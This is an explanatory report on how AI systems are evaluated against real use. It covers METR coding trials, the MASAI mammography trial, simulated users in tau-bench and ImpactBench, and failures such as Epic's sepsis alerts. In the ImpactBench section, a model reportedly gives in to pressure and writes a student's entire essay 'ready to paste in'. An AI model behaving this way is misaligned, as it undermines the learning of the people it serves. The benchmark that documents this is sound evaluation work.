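### What the coding benchmarks showed at the time

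When METR ran the trial, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each one, the model changes the code, and unit tests check whether the changes work.

A patch can pass the tests and still not be good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

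Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and others were too badly written. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with unit tests. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since each had only one attempt and no feedback. Human programmers usually revise their patches after a review.

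A simple calculation shows how a good benchmark score can go with a slowdown. Suppose a task takes a developer t minutes by hand, and asking the AI and checking its work takes m minutes. If the AI's patch is usable with probability p, and the developer otherwise starts again, the expected time is

m + (1 − p)·t

If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and asking and checking take 25 minutes, a 50% success rate gives an expected time of 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 minutes, a small saving. If only half of the patches counted as successes are usable, the success rate falls to 25% and the expected time rises to 70 minutes, 17% longer than doing the task by hand. These figures are invented, and developers can often reuse part of a failed patch, but they show why a company needs to know the checking time as well as the score.

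### Later results with better tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers returning from the original trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

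Both results point to a speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

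Suppose a developer has four tasks that each take two hours by hand and 10% less with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 28 hours to 9.2, a saving of 67%. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the study, the researchers measure a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than in the first trial. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

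Evidence from people's normal use of AI can instead overstate its benefits. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR staff members completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on their overall gain, because the figures cover only tasks for which the staff chose to use the agent.

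Time saved on a task also differs from the value of the extra work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to measure gains in value rather than speed. It gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. The researcher saves a week only if they would otherwise have built the dashboard. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) considers an estimate that Claude cuts the time for the tasks people give it by 80%. Under a standard economic assumption, this fivefold speed-up would raise total output by only about 17%, and METR thinks even that is probably too high.

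The first trial is therefore good evidence that a benchmark score and users' own impressions can both mislead, but its results are not a reliable estimate of how much today's tools help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single trial's findings as specific to the combination of model, users and tasks tested.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

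The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the usual method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

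Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next round. The table also includes the detection rate and reading work from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises:

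| Outcome | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work | Usual amount | 44% less |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevented interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively.

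The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because it is calculated from the first two rows (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is 80.5%). Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number that appeared before the next screening fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have taken more than two years to cause symptoms. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes most of the additional cancers as small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

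Even with these limits, the result is a clear success, because patients did at least as well by the measures in the trial and radiologists had much less to read. Non-randomised studies of screening programmes in Germany and Denmark also found that more cancers were detected with AI. In Germany, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

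### Why it may have worked

The way MASAI divided the work explains most of the time saved. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist each, and the rest went to two. For every 100 women, that makes 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings, compared with 200 if two radiologists read every mammogram. This is a 45% reduction, almost exactly what the trial measured.

It doesn't explain the extra cancers found, because no mammogram had more readers than in the usual method. Radiologists more likely found them because the AI's marks and risk scores showed where to look and which images needed the most attention. If 5 of every 6 cancers were in the highest-scoring 10% of mammograms, a radiologist reading that group would see cancer in one of every 20 cases, compared with one in 167 in ordinary screening, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. A mark on an image is also quick to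 check. Marks have helped in colonoscopy too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't.

MASAI tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed. It also doesn't contradict the experiments in which radiologists overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. Those experiments deliberately included many such cancers. In ordinary screening, a radiologist using AI may overlook more of the cancers it misses and still find more cancers overall, because its correct marks help the radiologist find the others.

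Other arrangements can reduce the risk that a wrong result from the AI will sway the reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This takes more work than MASAI's method, but it preserves two independent opinions.

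The same paper reports that the software correctly classifies about half of interval cancers in tests. In practice, the measured fall in interval cancers was 12%, which could have been due to chance and was smaller than the fall of about half that a hospital might have expected. One possible reason is that radiologists sometimes judged a mark harmless. In a standalone test of the software, that cancer counts as found, but the patient benefits only if the radiologist calls her back.

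### The argument for removing the human

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, for most patients, the best choice would be to let either a radiologist or the AI make the diagnosis alone, depending on the AI's prediction. Showing the AI's estimate to a radiologist would rarely be the best choice unless radiologists learned to use it better. This is a more limited conclusion than letting GPT-4 decide every case, which may seem to follow if GPT-4 alone scores 92% and doctors using it score 76%.

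The argument gets stronger as AI improves. By the formula for team accuracy, nurses who reject 2% of good advice from an assistant that is right 95% of the time have to correct 38% of its mistakes to do as well as the assistant alone. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, the same nurses would do worse than it does alone even if they corrected every mistake. To match it, they would also have to reject no more than about 1% of its good advice.

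This arithmetic is correct, but it supports removing people only if the test cases match real ones, average accuracy is the right measure, and someone can still answer for failures and recover from them.

#### Do the test cases match real ones?

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 relied on information that doctors had already collected by taking patients' histories, examining them and ordering tests. The researchers had also chosen and edited the cases, leaving out both simple and extremely rare ones. If a hospital removed the doctor, it would also lose the person who collected the information.

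Breast imaging studies also suggest that test sets can overstate how well AI performs relative to radiologists. A review of 16 studies, summarised in *ESR Essentials*, found that AI alone had a higher AUC than radiologists in reader studies of ordinary mammograms (0.87 versus 0.81). But when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in consecutive screening cases, they performed about equally well. Reader studies usually contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and radiologists may behave differently when they know that no patient depends on the answer.

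Supporters of automation can reply that these gaps are closing. AMIE, the Google system that interviews patients, collected its own information, and a hospital can give an AI the clinical history that the X-ray model lacked. Some autonomous systems have also passed tests in real clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI screened for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist checking its results. The AI detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. The trial is much better evidence for automation than a score on selected images, but it covers only one narrow task.

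#### Is average accuracy the right measure?

Suppose the triage assistant alone makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 patients, ranking 10 heart attacks too low and 40 sprains too high. Nurses using it make 60 mistakes, ranking 4 heart attacks too low and 56 sprains too high. The assistant alone is more accurate, at 95% to the nurses' 94%, but the nurses miss six fewer heart attacks and raise 16 more false alarms. Missing a heart attack is surely more than 16 / 6, or about 2.7, times as bad as a false alarm, so the nurses do better overall.

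But the developer could also adjust the assistant to rank more patients as urgent. It might then miss only four heart attacks and still raise fewer false alarms than the nurses. A fair comparison would let the AI make the same trade-off as the people. People also may not catch the AI's most dangerous mistakes. In the British mammogram study, readers using the AI found fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did without it.

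An average score also doesn't show which cases the AI handles well and which the radiologists do. Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to divide cases between them depends on those differences. A hospital that knew only the two overall scores would have to give every case to the AI or every case to the radiologists.

#### Who answers for failures, and who can recover from them?

A hospital can usually identify who is responsible for a doctor's bad decision, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes responsibility for an AI's decision as spread across its developers, the organisation that deploys it and its users. An AI can also make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a hundred radiologists are unlikely to start missing the same kind of tumour at the same time. If an update goes wrong, somebody has to notice, stop the system and do the work without it. That is hard if the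 hospital has laid off its radiologists or they have lost the skill.

Defenders of automation can answer that a human in the loop often provides less protection than it seems to. A nurse who must approve 300 recommendations an hour can take the blame for a mistake but has little chance of preventing it. People who see one case at a time may also miss a gradual decline in the AI's performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that doctors can spot an output that plainly contradicts the patient in front of them. It adds that routine use of one sepsis model did not reveal that its estimates had become unreliable across patients as a whole. A named doctor who checks a random sample of the AI's decisions every week, and has authority to switch it off, might provide more accountability than a signature on every case.

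That is a reasonable reply where staff can still take over and mistakes are discovered in time to correct them. It is weaker in emergency triage, where a weekly check would reveal a missed heart attack too late.

Removing people is also only one possible response to a disappointing trial. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a trial may find no benefit because of how an algorithm delivers its help, in which case the developer should change that. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so its success supports replacing the second reader in most cases, but not replacing a sole reader.

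To test that further step, a screening programme could let the AI clear the lowest-scoring mammograms alone for a random half of women, then compare interval cancers in the two groups two years later. The trial would have to be very large, because MASAI enrolled almost 106,000 women and its results are still compatible with an 18% rise in interval cancers.

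## Can simulated users replace people in tests?

Trials with people are slow and expensive. Even ChatBench, which used short exam questions, needed 650 participants. Developers of chatbots and agents therefore often have a second language model play the user. Such a test resembles a conversation more closely than a list of questions does, but simulated users behave differently from people, and an agent that does well with them may do worse with customers.

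### How τ-bench works

τ-bench is a benchmark for agents that handle customer service for a shop or an airline. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a card that describes what the customer wants. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, give several examples. In one, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The test then runs as follows:

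1. A language model receives the card and writes the customer's first message.
2. The agent, which has not seen the card, replies. It has the shop's rules, and tools for looking up and changing orders in a database.
3. The two models exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
4. A program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state, and whether the agent's messages contain any information the card asked for, such as the size of a refund.

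The agent has to get everything right to pass. If it exchanges the keyboard correctly but picks the wrong thermostat, it fails the task.

A developer can run such a test after every update without recruiting anyone. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected 48,540 simulated conversations for ImpactBench. At ChatBench's basic rate of $5 for nine conversations, collecting that many with people would cost about $27,000 in pay alone, and the developer would have to spend that amount again for the next version. A simulated customer can also repeat a task without remembering the last attempt.

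### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. In the study, 451 American adults played the customer, covering all 165 tasks with three conversations per task. The researchers then had 31 models play the customer on the same tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

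They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six things:

- communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages
- how much information the customer gives, and how early
- clarification, including questions and expressions of doubt
- reactions to errors, such as frustration or a change of approach
- outcomes, meaning how closely the agent's success rates match those it has with people
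- ratings, meaning how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's

For the first four, the researchers counted features of the messages. If a feature appears at a rate M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3%, so its score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The overall index is the average of the six parts. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7, while the best simulator scored 76.0:

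| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
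| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

The index is a poor guide for a developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a lower index than GPT-3.5-turbo because it sounds less like a person, but its outcomes matched people's as closely as one group of people matched another. The outcomes score compares averages over groups of tasks, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out. Newer models weren't reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

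### How simulated customers behave

The simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite than people. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%.

Simulated users also gave more information at once. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the order number if the customer had it. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

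Simulated users expressed doubt more or less often than people did, depending on the model. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, a small model that its developers trained to imitate users, hedged in only 3.0%.

Finally, people complained more than simulated users when things went wrong. After an agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, one participant twice wrote "Wrong reservation". In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing which booking it needed and moved on to adding bags. This part of the index is the least certain, because the researchers searched for specific words in all the customer's messages, not only in those that followed a mistake.

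Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put agents in "easy mode". The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators, and it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's rating of the agent's resemblance to a human was higher than people's by 55% of the scale's length.

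### Errors in both directions

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulator. On the retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

They then chose 18 retail tasks for a comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To sort tasks by difficulty, they had run each one five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. The success rate with American participants was 45.2%.

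That five-point difference is an average of larger errors in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Counting overestimates and underestimates alike, the error averaged 15.1 points across the six levels.

Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that would succeed on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some tasks may have been labeled "impossible" only because of unlucky runs, and would have looked easier in a second set of simulations too. Zhou and colleagues also found an average gap of 8.1 points between one group of people and another on a similar measure, so even a perfect simulator would not score zero.

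Neither problem easily explains why the simulator suited some groups better than others, since everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Simulator's average error, in points | Agent's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
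| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the simulator's average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4% against 50.6%, and this gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Because everyone in the first group was white and everyone in the second was Black, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. But a developer who tested only with the simulator would not have learned of the gap.

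### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and that the agent usually did somewhat better with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues stress that simulation is too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues found that it was too hard on some tasks. Both can be true, because a simulator can overestimate average success while underestimating success on the hardest tasks. The studies disagree more directly about message length. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human customers wrote about the same number of words per message. Their study compared people with only one simulator, on far fewer tasks, which may explain the difference.

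In both studies, part of the gap in success may come from the card rather than the conversation. If a participant overlooks the condition about the backlight and accepts a keyboard without one, the agent has done what the customer asked, but the database is wrong, so τ-bench records a failure. This mistake wouldn't arise with real customers, who have no card to misread. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with the simulator. Participants in the larger study judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Together these figures imply that people thought the agent had succeeded about 68% of the time, a little above the official 63.6%.

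Neither team found an instruction that reliably made a simulator more like people. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as they had hoped, but it expressed too much doubt, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to use polite words sparingly, its average error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and home city improved its match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city worsened its match with Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

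### Simulated patients in the Oxford study

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with language models in place of the participants. Each simulated patient received a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. The real participants did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively.

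The simulated patients also barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When they scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another at choosing a course of action, people scored only about 2 or 3 points higher on average, depending on the chatbot. Simulated and human scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but they don't support relying on the simulation.

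One cause may be that ten runs of the same model vary less than ten real patients would. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose the wrong one.

### Training a simulator on real conversations

ChatBench provides the best evidence that simulators can improve. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o exam questions and told it to act as a user who wanted the answers. For each question, it wrote a first message, then after each reply either asked something else or gave its final answer. Before training, it made too few of the mistakes people make, so the simulations greatly overestimated how well people would do. The researchers trained it on real users' conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159.

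The table gives the correlation between each method's accuracy on a question and that of real people using the same chatbot:

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less well than giving the chatbot the question directly. After training, it was clearly better for GPT-4o but only slightly better for Llama. Adding a simulated user therefore doesn't always make a test more realistic, though a developer could easily assume it does.

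Chang and colleagues released the trained simulators in July 2025. Their test used new questions but the same two chatbots and the same kind of participants, so it doesn't show that the simulators would work for a chatbot people haven't used yet, which is the case developers care about most. Training on some other set of human conversations may not be enough, since the four simulators in the τ-bench comparison that were trained to imitate users or behave more like people scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index.

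### A benchmark of effects on people, without people

ImpactBench, released in October 2026, is meant to measure whether chatbots are good or bad for the people who use them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wrote 809 criteria, such as whether a model encourages users to think for themselves or flatters them excessively. Each criterion has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and they tested ten models on all of them.

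Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Its instructions included a character, a goal and moves to make at certain points. In one scenario, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, and stresses in the third message that the enrolment deadline is close. The planned moves give every model a similar test, while the simulated user still adapts to what the model writes.

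The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the conversations that tested for it. They did worst on learning. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 played both the assistant and a student who asked for a thesis and an outline for a psychology paper. After some pressure, the assistant produced the whole essay, "ready to paste in".

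The transcript is good evidence that the model will write a student's essay, but it can't show how much less a student would learn as a result, because no student took part. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measure stand-ins for effects on people. Researchers could measure the effect on learning by randomly assigning students to chatbots with high and low scores, then testing them a month later without AI.

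The failure rates also don't measure how often these failures happen in daily life, because the simulated users were trying to make the models fail. Reviewers judged that the simulated users applied significant or extreme pressure in 70.9% of a sample of conversations. Reviewers also rated 81.4% of the sample at least somewhat realistic. That is reassuring about single conversations, but a set of messages can be far more polite and uniform than real ones even if each message looks realistic.

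### Checking a simulator against people

Simulated users are good at finding faults. If an agent refunds the wrong order after a plausible message, the developer should fix the fault whether a person or a simulator wrote the message. A run without failures is much weaker evidence about how the agent will handle real users, since the simulator may never send the kind of three-word reply that confuses the agent.

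Developers mostly want simulators for comparing agents, but there is little evidence about how well this works. A simulator that inflates every agent's score by 10 points still ranks them correctly, but uneven inflation can reverse the ranking. Suppose agent A scores 78% in simulation and agent B scores 72%, but the simulator inflates A's score by 14 points and B's by only 4, because A relies on customers giving all the details at once. With people, A would score 64% and B 68%. Both τ-bench studies had people talk to only one agent, so they can't show how often such reversals happen.

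Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The developer should check whether the agents' ranking stays the same, and keep the conversations used to improve the simulator separate from those used to test it. Seshadri and colleagues add that developers should try several simulators and recruit varied participants. But agreement between simulators is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because most simulators in the larger study erred in the same direction.

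The sample of human conversations can't be too small. With 400 per agent, the margin of error on the gap between agents A and B would be about ±6.6 points, too wide to tell 64% from 68%. Reducing it to ±4 points would take about 1,100 conversations per agent. A developer who can't afford that could still have 50 people try each agent and read the transcripts for behaviour the simulator never produced.

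## Which failures in real use does each kind of test reveal or miss?

The best way to judge a test is by whether it would have caught failures that later happened. Some of the best-documented failures are old and involve software that developers have since changed or withdrawn, but the gaps in testing that allowed them are still common.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists when Google offered software to screen for diabetic retinopathy. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take ten weeks. The software could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

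*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested deep learning software on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. The software detected 97% of the cases serious enough for a referral, while the programme's human graders detected 74%. It correctly cleared 96% of the other photographs, and the graders cleared 98%. But the researchers had left out 4,595 photographs, about 15% of the total, because the grader, the software or both judged them unreadable. They warned that this might have inflated the results.

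Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. If one in five photographs is rejected and each patient has two, 20% to 40% of patients will have at least one rejected, depending on how often both are. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, and one nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

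The benchmark contained some evidence of the first problem. Its developers could have counted every unreadable photograph as a failure to give a result, which would have warned clinics to expect many of them. But stored photographs could not have shown that the internet was slow or that a needless referral might cost a patient a day's pay. A usability test in a bright room with a fast connection would have missed these problems too. Visiting the clinics, which is the first step in human factors work, revealed them.

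Google then had eye specialists review unreadable images before anyone referred the patient, according to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. In the clinical study that ran alongside the fieldwork, the software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, about as good as the specialists who checked its work (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). The benchmark had broadly predicted how well the software would read usable photographs. "Unusable", the National Academies committee's word for the system in these clinics, is therefore too harsh a word for the software itself.

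### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes medical records software, sells a model that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to those at risk. The model's first version, since replaced, did badly in independent tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research in which this version detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

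One reason was that the model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, its reported accuracy of 87% fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. A model that relies on the order for a blood culture can look accurate on old records but gives the doctor who placed the order no new information.

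A better benchmark, which gave the model only the data available before staff acted, would have revealed this without any nurses. A one-hour test with users would probably have missed it. Nurses in a simulation can show that they understand an alert and know what to do next, but they can't tell that real alerts will come too late.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Despite these good scores, staff still received many alerts, most of them false.

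How common false alarms appear to be depends on what the testers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers judged each hospital stay as a whole, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When they judged each prediction separately, the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were correct. If a patient without sepsis sets off six alerts, they count as one false alarm when the stay is judged as a whole, even though a nurse has to deal with all six.

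Johns Hopkins developed a rival system, TREWS, with continuing advice from nurses and intensive care doctors, and a trial at several sites found that it reduced deaths from sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites this involvement as a major reason for the better results. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ in their training data, how they define what they predict, and the support hospitals gave them.

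### Why people ignore accurate tools

An accurate tool can still produce mostly false alerts when the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a tool flags 95% of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). If 2% of 10,000 patients have the condition, the tool flags 190 of the 200 who have it and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 who don't. Only 190 of its 680 alerts, or 28%, are correct.

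In general, with sensitivity s, specificity t and prevalence p, the share of alerts that are true is

s·p / (s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p))

For the same tool, this gives:

| Share of patients with the condition | Share of alerts that are true |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 9% |

If a developer tests the tool on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, 95% of its alerts will be true. In a hospital where 2% of patients are sick, only 28% will be. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would increase the hospital's share of true alerts only to 29%, but raising the specificity to 99% instead would increase it to 66%.

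An alert that is right 28% of the time is still informative, since a flagged patient is 14 times as likely as average to have the condition. But staff have to investigate each false alert, while they hardly notice the 9,310 healthy patients the tool did not flag. After enough false alerts, staff may develop alert fatigue. At one major health system, they acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis alerts in 2023, although their workload may also have been a cause.

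A recent survey suggests that radiologists can come to see such tools the same way. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) questioned 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for an American national service and used FDA-cleared software that marks possible bleeding in the skull.

| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
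| --- | --- |
| The AI correctly identifies most cases of bleeding | 32.3% |
| False alerts are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| I look less thoroughly when the AI reports no bleeding | 6.2% |

Del Gaizo and colleagues describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a tool performs well by technical measures but its users find it inaccurate because most of its alerts are false. Radiologists complained that calcium deposits and image artefacts set off false alerts. Some said the AI mostly found obvious bleeds or delivered its result too late. If radiologists trust a tool only when it agrees with them, it can rarely correct their mistakes.

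The survey didn't measure the software's accuracy, so it can't show whether the radiologists were right to distrust it. Their answers are also weak evidence of how they behave. Only 6.2% said they looked less thoroughly after a negative result, but in the British mammogram experiment, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they read without it. People may not notice that they are checking less, or may not want to admit it.

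Before it buys a tool, a hospital can use the benchmark results and the prevalence of the condition among its own patients to predict what share of alerts will be false. To learn how staff will react to those false alerts, it needs a trial of several weeks in ordinary work. A seeded-error test in which a fifth of the cases are positive would not show this reaction, because most of the alerts would be true.

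### The Uber test car

People who supervise an automated system can also become less attentive when nothing goes wrong for long periods. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at a phone.

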